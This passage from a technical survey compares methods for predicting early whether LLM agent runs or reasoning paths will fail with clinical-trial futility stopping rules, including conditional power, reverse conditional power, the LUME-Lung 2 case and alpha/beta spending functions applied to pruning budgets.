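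The researchers identified switches in approach by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". At least one appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence predicted the outcome poorly before the last switch and better afterwards, even among questions of similar difficulty. On hard questions, its AUROC rose from 0.49 one step before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

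This suggests that switching makes early confidence a weaker predictor, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when confidence predicts the outcome better anyway. Switching seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Confidence was also a weak predictor early on in Humanity's Last Exam, where only 37% of runs contained a detected switch. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found on BrowseComp.

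Early prediction remained weak when Li and colleagues changed the wording of the confidence question, which is another possible cause. In the main experiments, agents rated how likely the next step was to produce useful information, which differs from the chance of eventual success. They tested two versions that asked about the final answer instead, using one model on two benchmarks.

They also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent pauses and replans during the run. In the other, the agent finishes the run and, if its final confidence is below 90, starts again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For two models on all three benchmarks, restarting after completion gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps. This supports waiting for the final score, although the restarted agent has the advantage of knowing which answer to avoid. The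 comparison also does not test pruning directly, because replanning continues the path.

### Task length, model and type of signal

Two studies of software and web agents help explain why Ruan and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure from an agent's ten least probable tokens at each step, the length of its output and how much it repeated itself. *Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) merged ten attempts at a software repair task into one graph of actions and predicted whether the attempts would collectively succeed.

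| Study | Task | Signal | Point of prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | TextCraft, two of three models | Activations | Round 1 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Ruan and colleagues | WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | Activations | Rounds 1 and 3 | 0.59 and 0.90 |
| Pham and colleagues | Web questions, 30-billion-parameter model | Token probabilities, length, repetition | First 4–5 steps | 0.6–0.7 |
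| Pham and colleagues | Web questions, Qwen3-1.7B | Same | Early steps | About 0.5 |
| Pham and colleagues | Software repair | Same | First 10 steps | 0.6–0.7 |
| Kim and Yoo | Software repair | Graph of ten attempts | Halfway | Up to 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues | Web research | Stated confidence | Halfway and end | 0.60 and 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Stated confidence | Halfway and end | 0.66–0.78 and 0.79–0.87 |

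Task length accounts for some of the difference. Ruan and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop. Over a third of their runs finished within two rounds, so a check after round one came at least halfway through those runs. Li and colleagues included only runs of 11 or more steps in their analysis over time, and BrowseComp runs averaged about 32 steps.

But length cannot be the only factor, because prediction was still modest on the web questions of Pham and colleagues, which usually took two to four steps. Command-line tasks, where agents run commands on a computer, were more predictable halfway through than web research. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files and constrain what the agent can do next, while a web search makes no lasting changes. Agents also switched approach less often on the command-line tasks, about twice per run.

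Model size explains less. Kimi K2.6, the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, had the best halfway AUROC (0.67), but the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower (0.56) than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 (0.58). The models also differed in design and training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

The evidence that the type of signal matters is better. Ruan and colleagues compared signals on the same runs. In the first round, features of the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance, while the activation probe already matched or exceeded the best level those features reached two or three rounds later. For Qwen3-1.7B, Pham and colleagues' signals were no better than guessing, whereas the activation probe reached 0.81 on TextCraft, but the two studies used different tasks.

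Li and colleagues had another model read BrowseComp runs and look for repeated failed searches, but they did not test activations. Halfway through a run, this monitor scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence, so their low figures do not show that early prediction is impossible. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81.

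A modest signal can still be useful if the system prunes cautiously. Pham and colleagues cut the energy used by failed runs by 15–20% while losing fewer than 5% of successes. Stopping runs too readily sometimes increased the waste, because the energy already used by runs that would have succeeded was wasted too.

### Predicting the question or the path

Most of these AUROCs pool runs on different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks absent from its training data, so memorising particular tasks would not help it, but it can still learn to recognise hard ones. Kim and Yoo predict the collective result of ten attempts, so their score doesn't rank the individual attempts. Their system uses it to decide when to hand the work to a stronger model.

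Pruning parallel paths requires ranking attempts at the same question, and the evidence that early scores can do this is much weaker. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compared successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task. Early in the run, behaviour-based scores, published monitors and activation probes all had AUROCs of only 0.50–0.55, so better access to the model did not solve the problem. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents.

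The study then replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84–0.93. Using predicted difficulty to decide which tasks got more computation worked better than only stopping runs early.

Bulut found the same problem in mathematical reasoning. A reconstruction of a published early probe reached an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when paths from different problems were pooled, but 0.496 when paths were compared within the same problem. On 192,000 paths from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of problem difficulty that ignored the path's text reached 0.873. In a separate test planned in advance, adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The margin of error for this gain included zero, but also allowed for a moderate benefit.

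*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a gap between how well success can be predicted across questions and within the same question. Its probe could predict success before the model could answer from the prefix, and the probe's AUROC first fell and then rose along the path. The early signal could come from the question's difficulty, since information about difficulty is available before any progress on the solution.

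Some evidence suggests that correct and wrong paths differ early on. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On artificial logic problems, Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of paths that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether a path would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, it ranked the correct path above a wrong one for the same question 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%).

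A simple word-based classifier did about as well on those pairs, so the signal was also visible in the text. Both seem to have mainly detected paths that would soon settle on a wrong answer. The probe ranked pairs correctly 76% of the time when the wrong path gave its answer first, and 52% otherwise. The result may not generalise. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems and 57% on a related model, and neither figure was clearly different from chance.

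## Conditional power and stopping a clinical trial for futility

When early scores predict the outcome only weakly, how many paths a system abandons that would have succeeded depends on how its stopping rule handles a bad start. Medical statisticians have worked on such rules for decades, because a clinical trial can also look hopeless halfway through and still succeed.

### Looking at a trial before it ends

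In a typical late-stage trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a control, such as a placebo, and compare the two groups at the end. They then calculate a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, the z-score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers usually count a benefit as statistically significant if the z-score exceeds 1.96.

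A type I error is finding a significant benefit from a treatment that does not work. With a cutoff of 1.96, this happens in 2.5% of trials of useless treatments. A type II error is failing to reach significance when the treatment does work. Statisticians write its probability as β and call 1 − β the trial's power. Power depends on the size of the treatment's effect, so the planners assume an effect and recruit enough patients to detect it, usually with 80% or 90% power.

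In an interim analysis, a committee examines the results before all the data are in. It may stop the trial because the benefit is already clear, or for futility, because a significant benefit has become unlikely. Stopping for benefit adds chances of a type I error, and stopping for futility adds chances of a type II error. Statisticians can use a spending function to divide the allowed probability of either error across several interim analyses.

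In *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025) distinguish two situations that are both called futility. In a trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 outpatients, only five of the 558 patients who had started treatment had any of the events the treatment was meant to prevent. The organisers stopped the trial because it could not have shown whether the treatment worked. An HIV vaccine trial with more than 5,000 participants, by contrast, showed that the vaccine did not work. Most statistical rules for futility estimate only whether the final result will be significant, not whether a non-significant result would be useful.

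### Deriving conditional power

Conditional power is the probability that a trial will end with a significant result, given its data so far and an assumed effect. It is easiest to derive for a trial in which each patient receives both treatments in random order and contributes one number, the difference between the two outcomes. Suppose these differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The trial will enrol N patients, and the differences of the first n add up to S(n). The final z-score will be S(N)/√N.

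Two quantities describe an interim analysis after n of the N planned patients. The information fraction, t = n/N, is the share of the planned evidence collected. In survival trials, t is instead the number of deaths or other events observed divided by the planned number. The B-value, B(t) = S(n)/√N, is the part of the final z-score accumulated so far. It equals √t times the current z-score, so at t = 1 it is the final z-score.

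Let θ be the z-score that the trial would reach on average if it ran to the end. The patients still to come are independent of those already observed. They will add an amount with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t. If the B-value is now b, the final z-score therefore has mean b + θ(1 − t) and standard deviation √(1 − t). The probability that it exceeds 1.96 is

CP = Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)),

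where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues work through a trial with 85% power that has a z-score of only 0.3 at the halfway point. Its B-value is 0.3 × √0.5 = 0.212. A power of 85% corresponds to θ = 3, so if the planned effect is real, the second half should add 1.5 to the B-value. The expected final z-score is then about 1.71, and the conditional power is 0.36. If the second half instead adds only 0.212, as the first half did, the expected final z-score is 0.424 and the conditional power is about 0.01.

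The same data thus support either continuing or stopping, depending on the effect assumed for the remaining patients. The planned effect now looks doubtful, because if θ were 3, only about 3% of trials would have a z-score of 0.3 or lower at the halfway point. But the current trend comes from half the data and may be far from the true effect.

Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional power and friends*, treat this as an estimation problem. Conditional power depends on the unknown true effect, so every figure a committee sees is an estimate. In their example, with an interim analysis after 26 of 79 patients, the estimate based on the current trend varied most from trial to trial. It uses the interim data twice, as the result so far and as the forecast for the remaining patients, and ignores the uncertainty in that forecast. The estimate based on the planned effect was the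 most accurate when the true effect was about as large as planned or larger, but it was much less accurate when the true effect was small.

### How many good trials each rule stops

Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982), in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed stochastic curtailment, which stops a trial once conditional power shows that the final result is nearly certain. For futility, the rule stops the trial when conditional power under the planned effect falls to a threshold Γ, usually 0.2 or less. If the planned effect is real, the type II error rate is at most β/(1 − Γ), however often the committee reviews the data.

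To derive this bound, suppose the committee monitors continuously and the planned effect is real. In every trial that would end without significance, conditional power falls to zero, so it passes Γ on the way and the rule stops the trial there. The rule also stops some trials that would have reached significance, because each trial still has probability Γ of doing so when it is stopped. A share 1 − Γ of the stopped trials would therefore have failed. Those failures make up β of all trials, so the rule stops a share β/(1 − Γ) of all trials.

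With 90% power and a threshold of 0.2, the rule stops an average of 125 out of every 1,000 trials of a treatment that works as planned. Of those 125, 100 would have failed anyway and 25 would have succeeded. Without the rule, 900 of the 1,000 would have succeeded, so the false-prune rate, as the term is used for reasoning paths, is 25 out of 900, or 2.8%. The rate is lower if the data are checked only a few times during the trial.

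The argument requires only that conditional power be a true probability, and does not depend on the normal distribution. Being a true probability makes conditional power a martingale, which means its expected future value always equals its present value. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, explain that Lan and colleagues used a general inequality for martingales to limit errors when a trial stops early. Because the inequality gives only an upper limit, Holmes and Walker use simulation to set their own threshold for stopping early for benefit, which keeps the same error rate and makes the test more powerful.

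The bound does not hold if the committee calculates conditional power from the current trend. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues examined a trial with 90% power, six equally spaced looks and a rule that stops it if conditional power calculated this way drops below 0.2. The type II error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.306, so the rule stops about 23% of the trials that would have succeeded.

Most of the trouble comes from the early looks. The true value of θ is 3.24, but after a sixth of the data its estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The trend-based rule stops the trial if the estimate is below about 1.2, which happens by chance in one good trial in five. The rule based on the planned effect would almost never stop a good trial this early, because five sixths of the data are still to come.

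A limit on lost successes also depends on the treatment effect assumed in calculating it. Li, Herrmann and Rauch (2020), in *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs*, warn that the loss of power can become unacceptably high if the true effect is smaller than assumed. They recommend using the smallest effect that would matter to patients instead of the effect researchers expect. They also set separate limits on the probability of stopping a trial of a treatment that works and on the resulting loss of power. The two differ because some wrongly stopped trials would not have reached significance anyway.

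### LUME-Lung 2

The LUME-Lung 2 trial shows what can happen when a committee follows the trend. It tested nintedanib, a cancer drug, in patients with advanced lung cancer who had already received one course of chemotherapy. All patients received the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed, plus either nintedanib or a placebo. Independent central reviewers judged the main outcome, progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The planners wanted 713 progressions or deaths, enough for 90% power to detect a 22% reduction in their rate.

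The trial had one interim analysis, planned for the halfway point. The guideline was to consider stopping if conditional power under the current trend was below 0.20. The central reviewers had assessed only patients whose disease had progressed, so the committee used the trial doctors' judgements instead. In March 2011, after 346 events, the rate of progression or death was only 8% lower with nintedanib. Conditional power was 0.103, and the committee recommended stopping enrolment.

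When enrolment ended in June 2011, 713 of a planned 1,300 patients had joined, according to *Nintedanib plus pemetrexed versus placebo plus pemetrexed* (Hanna, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016). The researchers carried out the main analysis in July 2012, when the central reviewers had counted 498 events. The rate of progression or death was 17% lower with nintedanib, and the p-value was 0.0435, below the usual limit of 0.05. The trial had therefore found a significant benefit even though it had been stopped for futility.

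Ortega‐Villa and colleagues reconstructed the interim z-score as about 0.733, with t = 0.485. Under the planned effect, conditional power would have been

Φ((0.733 × √0.485 + 3.24 × 0.515 − 1.96) / √0.515) = 0.62,

more than three times the threshold. The timing was also unlucky. In a later reanalysis at seven points between 10% and 70% of the events, conditional power based on the doctors' assessments dropped below 0.20 only around the time of the actual interim analysis.

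The case is weaker evidence of a lost success than it first appears. The median patient went 4.4 months without progression on nintedanib and 3.6 months on placebo, but Hanna and colleagues found no difference in overall survival. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2016), a follow-up analysis in February 2013 gave a p-value of 0.0506 for the main outcome, just short of significance. The p-value was 0.0865 when based on the doctors' own assessments, which the committee had used. Part of the reversal therefore came from a change of measure. Stopping enrolment also changed the trial, so nobody can know what the full 713 events would have shown.

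Other committees seem to have reasoned in the same way. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, collected 52 trials that had stopped for futility, 58% of which had no stopping rule fixed in advance. They could calculate conditional power themselves for 25 trials. Under the current trend, it was below 15% in 23 of them. Under the planned effect, it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. Those six might still have failed, since planners are often too optimistic about the effect.

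Calculating conditional power with the planned effect protects successful trials but makes it hard to stop the others early. Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014), in *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, simulated a single futility analysis in 33 British trials. With a threshold of 20% or 30%, the rule stopped none of the trials that had succeeded, but at the halfway point it stopped no trials. After three quarters of the planned patients, the 30% threshold stopped ten of the 23 trials that had recruited that many, which would have reduced the number recruited by 807.

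Only four of those 23 trials had succeeded, so the absence of wrongful stops offers limited reassurance. Sully and colleagues also based each decision on the average conditional power over 50,000 simulated runs of a trial, which removes the unlucky early results that cause wrongful stops in practice.

### Starting from the trials that succeed

Reverse conditional power avoids the choice of an assumed effect. It starts from trials that end with a z-score of exactly 1.96, which is barely significant, and asks what share of them had an interim result at least as poor as the present one. The formula is

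RCP = Φ((b − 1.96t) / √(t(1 − t))).

Reverse conditional power does not depend on the true effect θ. Once the final total is known, the order in which the patients arrived is a matter of chance, so the first half of the patients is like a random half. A trial that ends with a z-score of 1.96 is expected to have a B-value of about 0.98 at the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example with a z-score of 0.3, the reverse conditional power is 0.06, which means that about 6% of barely significant trials would have looked that poor at the halfway point.

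One rule stops a trial when this figure is 0.025 or less. Halfway through the trial, that requires a z-score of zero or below, which means no sign of benefit. A quarter of the way through, it requires a z-score of about −0.7 or below, so the treatment would have to look harmful. Trials that end well above 1.96 are even less likely to have had such a poor interim result. At any one look, the rule therefore stops at most 2.5% of the trials that would have succeeded.

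Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated the type II error rates of this rule and the trend-based rule for a trial with 90% power. The first row of the table is for a trial with no interim analysis, only a final analysis at the planned end.

| Looks, including the final one | Stop if trend-based conditional power is below 0.20 | Stop if reverse conditional power is below 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
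| 2 | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 11.2% |

With six looks, the reverse rule stops about 1.3% of trials that would have succeeded, compared with 23% for the trend-based rule. The two rules also use different thresholds, so the direction of the calculation doesn't explain the whole gap. In LUME-Lung 2, the reverse conditional power was 0.189, far above 0.025, so the trial would have continued.

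*Clinical trial designs based on sequential conditional probability ratio tests* (1998) introduced this approach and also defined the discordant probability, which is the chance that a trial with early stopping reaches a different conclusion from the same trial run to its planned end. This probability can be substantial even if both versions have the same overall error rates, because they may be right in different cases. Similarly, a system that prunes reasoning paths can match the accuracy of one that finishes every path and still fail on some problems that the other solves.

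Predictive power is a compromise between the planned effect and the current trend. To calculate it, statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution for the effect based on earlier knowledge, update it with the interim data, and average conditional power over the updated distribution. In the halfway example, a prior for θ centred on the planned value of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a predictive power of 0.20, between the 0.36 for the planned effect and the 0.01 for the trend. If the prior has no spread, predictive power is 0.36, the same as for the planned effect.

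If the prior is so wide that it carries no information, predictive power falls to 0.06, the same as the reverse conditional power. The two formulas are then identical, even though reverse conditional power works backward from the final result. The trend-based figure is lower than both because it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated effect. When the trend is poor, that uncertainty raises the chance of recovery.

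### From trials to reasoning paths

A reasoning path resembles a trial in that a system observes part of it and has to decide whether the rest is worth completing. The main terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Clinical trial | Reasoning path |
|---|---|
| Data so far | Prefix |
| Interim analysis | Check |
| Significant result at the planned end | Correct final answer |
| Conditional power under the true effect | Completion value |
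| Conditional power under the current trend | Value estimate based on how the path is going |
| Predictive power | Value estimate that also draws on how other paths ended |
| Reverse conditional power | Share of eventually correct paths that scored this low |
| Power lost to futility stops, as a share of the original power | False-prune rate |

Like the conditional power that Kunzmann and colleagues describe, completion value is a true probability that the system can only estimate. Many value estimates resemble conditional power under the current trend. For example, a system that stops a path because token confidence was low over the last 2,048 tokens is using those tokens to predict the entire rest of the path. A path that begins with a difficult or uncertain passage may then be stopped even though it would have reached a correct answer, much as LUME-Lung 2 was stopped for futility but turned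 out to meet its primary endpoint.

A trained value estimate is closer to predictive power, with its training examples serving as the prior. Bi and colleagues, for instance, trained their module on how other prefixes ended, but the training set omitted the hardest problems, so the prior is weak on those. Reasoning paths have no close counterpart to a trial's planned effect, because nobody designs them to succeed at a chosen rate, as planners do when they design a trial to succeed 80% or 90% of the time if the treatment works.

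This difference greatly weakens the stochastic curtailment bound. Suppose a system knows the exact completion values, which start at V for every path on a problem, and prunes a path when its value falls to Γ. By the same argument as before, it prunes at most a share (1 − V)/(1 − Γ) of the paths, and at most a share Γ of those would have ended correctly. The false-prune rate is therefore at most

Γ(1 − V) / ((1 − Γ)V).

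With V = 0.9 and Γ = 0.2, as in the trial with 90% power, the false-prune rate is at most 2.8%. On a hard problem with V = 0.1, even a threshold of 0.05 allows a rate of up to 47%. In that worst case, the system prunes about 95% of the paths, and the few successes among them make up almost half of all successes. A threshold that is harmless on problems the model usually solves can therefore discard a large share of the correct paths on problems it seldom solves.

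To limit false prunes, a designer needs to know how often paths that ended correctly scored this low at the check, which is the question behind reverse conditional power. The designer can run a set of paths to the end, select the correct ones, and find the score that only 5% of them fell below. Pruning below that score at a single check should lose about 5% of successes on similar problems, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

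The formula supplies this distribution for a trial without any past data, but the designer has to measure it for reasoning paths, and it may not carry over to other problems. Even if losses stay within a 5% limit over a mixed set of problems, they can be much larger on the hard ones.

Small early trials of cancer drugs often use a two-stage design that minimises the expected number of patients when the drug does not work. Freitag, Li and Rauch (2024) note in *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* that this design often has an undesirably high probability of stopping a trial of a promising drug. Their alternative first limits wrongful stops and the loss of power, then maximises correct stops within those limits. A pruning rule tuned mainly to save tokens similarly risks abandoning promising reasoning paths too often.

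### Where the comparison fails

The formulas for trials need t, the share of the evidence that has arrived, but a reasoning path has no planned length. After 4,096 tokens, a path that will finish at 8,000 is about half complete, while one that will finish at 40,000 is about a tenth complete. The system cannot tell them apart by counting tokens. Length is also related to the outcome, since wrong paths tend to be longer, whereas a trial's planned size is unrelated to whether the treatment works. Using the maximum permitted length as the denominator would give every path the same t at a given token count, but would understate the progress of the short ones.

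Even if the length of a reasoning path were known, the conditional power calculation would be wrong, because it assumes that one patient's outcome does not affect the next patient's, and each reasoning step depends on the text before it. An early mistake may spoil every later step, which makes the outcome more predictable than in a trial, or the model may correct the mistake, which makes a low early score less informative. The steps also cannot be shuffled, whereas reverse conditional power is independent of the treatment effect only because patients arrive in random order.

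The curtailment bound holds even when steps depend on each other, because an exact completion value is still a true probability. It fails for reasoning paths because systems use estimates of that value, and they have no interim outcomes to check the estimates against. A trial committee can count how many patients have died or recovered, but a half-finished solution usually contains no part of the final result that anyone can mark right or wrong. In LUME-Lung 2, replacing the central reviewers with the trial's own doctors was enough to affect the conclusion, and a confidence score is a much less direct substitute for correctness than the doctors' assessments were for the reviewers'.

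The trial formulas also assume that the treatment's effect stays constant, although some treatments only begin to help after a delay. A model can drop its approach and switch to another, as the web research agents of Li, Yu and colleagues often did. Before the switch, the current trend describes only the old approach. No choice of θ can correct for this, because no single θ applies to the whole path.

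A futility stop in a trial is usually a recommendation. Committees also consider safety, other outcomes and new evidence from elsewhere, and they can decide to continue. Walter and colleagues found that data collection continued after the stop in about half of the trials where they could tell. Such data revealed the reversal in LUME-Lung 2. A pruning system acts automatically and usually deletes the path, so there is no later data to show that a stop was wrong. However, developers can run thousands of paths to the end in advance to measure how often a rule goes wrong, which would be impossible with trials.

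Finally, a trial has to meet a fixed threshold, whereas paths often compete with each other. If a system keeps the best eight of 64 paths, each path's survival depends on the other 63, so its own score is not enough to limit the chance of dropping it wrongly. The consequences of an error also differ. Wrongly stopping a trial may deprive future patients of a useful treatment, but losing one of 20 correct paths to the same answer may do no harm. Trials that compare several treatments at once are more like competing paths. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest that in a deadly disease such as Ebola, such a trial might drop poorly performing treatments more aggressively. That is reasonable when several candidates may work, but if only one does, as when a single path in 64 would reach the correct answer, aggressive dropping risks losing it.

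## Alpha and beta spending: dividing an error budget among repeated checks

If a threshold stops 5% of correct paths at one check, similar thresholds at several checks will together stop more than 5%, because a correct path has to pass them all. Medical statisticians faced the same problem in trials that stop early for benefit. They now set one error budget for the whole trial and use a spending function to divide it among their looks at the data.

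### Why repeated looks accumulate error

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. Researchers in 33 of them analysed the results while the trial was still running, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and six tested for a significant difference at each analysis.

If two treatments work equally well, a single test at the 5% level finds a false difference in 5% of trials. Each further test raises that error rate. Pocock calculated how fast it grows, and how strict each test has to be to keep the total at 5%.

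| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false difference if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

As the number of looks at the data grows without limit, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist approaches 100%. Pocock applied a correction for repeated looks to a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations at five looks. At the fifth look, the p-value was below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, so the trial had not shown a difference at the overall 5% level.

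Five looks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, give a total rate of 14% rather than 25% because they share data. The second look includes every patient from the first, so a trial with no false positive at one look will often have none at the next. If the five looks used separate data, the total would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Checks on a reasoning path also overlap because each prefix contains the previous one, but the amount of overlap depends on the scorer. A score that averages confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens may share no tokens with the score at the previous check, so errors could accumulate across checks faster than in a trial.

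### Which error a false prune is

The same mistake has different names in the two fields. A trial tests the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing, so wrongly stopping for futility is a type II error and spends beta.

For pruning, it is more convenient to test the hypothesis that a path will succeed. Stopping the path rejects that hypothesis, so stopping a path that would have succeeded is a type I error and spends alpha. Letting a path continue when it will fail is a type II error.

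This choice makes alpha the limit on the false-prune rate. As with reverse conditional power, the designer also doesn't have to assume an effect, because only the scores of paths that ended correctly are needed. The scores of wrong paths affect how much computation the rule saves, but not how many successes it loses.

### Two ways to spend 5%

A spending function α(t) gives the total error that a rule may have used by time t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It starts at zero and rises to the full budget α. Two shapes are standard. The O'Brien–Fleming type saves most of the budget for late looks:

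α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)],

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, or 1.96 for a 5% budget. The Pocock type spends more evenly:

α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

With a 5% budget, the permitted cumulative losses per 1,000 would-be successes are as follows.

| Time t | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 41 |
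| 1 | 50 | 50 |

Statisticians turn these totals into thresholds one look at a time (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*). They choose each new threshold so that the cumulative error reaches the permitted total, given the thresholds already used. In a trial, they calculate the necessary probabilities from the normal distribution.

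A designer of a pruning rule can do the same by counting. Suppose the designer has 1,000 paths that ended correctly and uses the Pocock type. At t = 0.25, the designer sets the threshold to stop the 17 lowest-scoring paths. At t = 0.5, the designer sets it to stop 14 of the remaining 983, for a total of 31, and at t = 0.75, to stop 10 more. Each threshold applies only to paths that survived the earlier ones, so the count automatically allows for overlap between checks.

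With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the first check is allowed to lose only about one success in 11,000. A sample of 1,000 is too small to set a threshold that strict, so in practice the first check would stop nothing.

The two fields also differ at t = 1. A trial makes its final test there, and the rest of beta covers the chance that a working treatment just misses significance. A path has finished by then, so it can no longer be pruned. If the last check is at t = 0.75, O'Brien–Fleming-type spending would leave more than half of the budget unspent. A designer who wants to use the whole budget can set t to 1 at the last check.

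The size of the budget affects the schedule too. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues note that the O'Brien–Fleming type is much less conservative for beta, which is usually 10–20%, than for alpha, which is often 2.5%. Doubling a pruning rule's budget from 5% to 10% of successes more than triples the number the formula lets it lose by the halfway point, from 5.6 to 20 per 1,000 successes.

### Choosing a clock

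Early methods required statisticians to fix the number and timing of looks in advance. Spending functions relax this requirement because the statistician can calculate the permitted error at whatever t a look occurs. However, the timing must not depend on the results. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of a committee that brings its next look forward because the current result is close to the stopping boundary, which can raise the error rate above the budget. A pruning system would make the same mistake if it checked a path more often when its score neared the threshold, unless the designer had calibrated the thresholds with those extra checks included.

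Nobody knows the true t of an unfinished reasoning path, but a spending function needs only a measure of progress that rises from 0 to 1, such as the number of tokens written divided by the maximum allowed. A poor measure wastes part of the error budget but does not push the total error rate above its limit.

However, it can concentrate the losses on slow paths. Suppose 800 of 1,000 correct paths have finished before the check at t = 0.75. Under the O'Brien–Fleming type, this check may stop 18 of the 200 correct paths still running, or 9%, although the rule stays within its overall budget of 5%. The Pocock type would stop about 10, or 5%. A schedule that spends late can therefore stop more of the correct paths that take long. A designer can prevent this by limiting losses among the paths still running at each check as well as among all paths.

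### Early checks save more but know less

Stopping a path a quarter of the way through saves three quarters of its tokens, while stopping it three quarters of the way through saves one quarter. The evidence improves in the other direction. A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong paths follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between them grows with √t and would reach two standard deviations at the end. If all paths have the same length and a designer spends the whole 5% budget at one check, the results are:

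| Time of the check | AUROC | Wrong paths stopped | Tokens saved on wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.25 | 0.76 | 26% | 19% |
| t = 0.5 | 0.84 | 41% | 20% |
| t = 0.75 | 0.89 | 53% | 13% |

The first two checks save about the same number of tokens, because the earlier one stops fewer paths but saves more on each. This holds only if the score is informative early. If the score were no better than chance at t = 0.25, the check would stop 5% of wrong paths and save less than 4% of their tokens, while losing just as many correct paths. Early scores are often close to chance at ranking attempts at the same question.

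Clinical trial designers face the same choice. *Efficient use of futility and efficacy interim analyses in group-sequential designs* (Rufibach and Wolbers, 2023) gives the example of a trial that needs 380 patients to have an event, such as death or disease progression, for 80% power. If the designers add a futility look after 30% of the events and a look for benefit after two thirds, they have to plan for 408 events to keep that power. But half of all trials of a useless drug stop at the futility look, as do 6% of trials of a drug that works as planned. On average, the trial needs 264 events if the drug is useless and 331 if it works.

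Rufibach and Wolbers warn that very early results vary too much to be reliable, and that stopping late may save little. In their example, recruitment would end after 37% of the events had occurred, so stopping for futility after that point could not reduce the number of people enrolled. Similarly, pruning a reasoning path cannot recover tokens that the path has already used.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues compare cautious and aggressive early spending using the gamma family of spending functions, in which a parameter γ controls how early the budget is spent. In a trial with 85% power and four equally spaced looks, a cautious setting (γ = −4) stops the trial at the first look only if the z-score is −1.06 or lower, meaning that the treatment looks harmful. An aggressive setting (γ = +2) stops it at 0.28 or lower, so it can stop the trial even when the treatment looks slightly beneficial. To keep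 85% power, the aggressive version needs about 34% more patients.

A real trial shows how this can cancel out the benefit of stopping early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a trial of two treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial had no formal stopping rule, planned for 377 events and found no significant difference. The reanalysis added looks after one third and two thirds of the events and compared spending functions. With the O'Brien–Fleming type, the trial needed 393 events and would have continued at both looks. With the Pocock type, it would have stopped for futility at the second look, correctly given the final result. But this design needed up to 503 events to keep its power, so its second look came after 335, only 42 events before the original trial's planned end.

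Starting more paths can compensate for a pruning rule's lost power, but making each path longer can't restore it. If pruning loses 5% of correct paths, starting about 5% more paths restores the expected number of correct paths that survive. This works well when correct paths are common, but it gives little protection on a problem where one path in several hundred succeeds.

### Binding and non-binding boundaries

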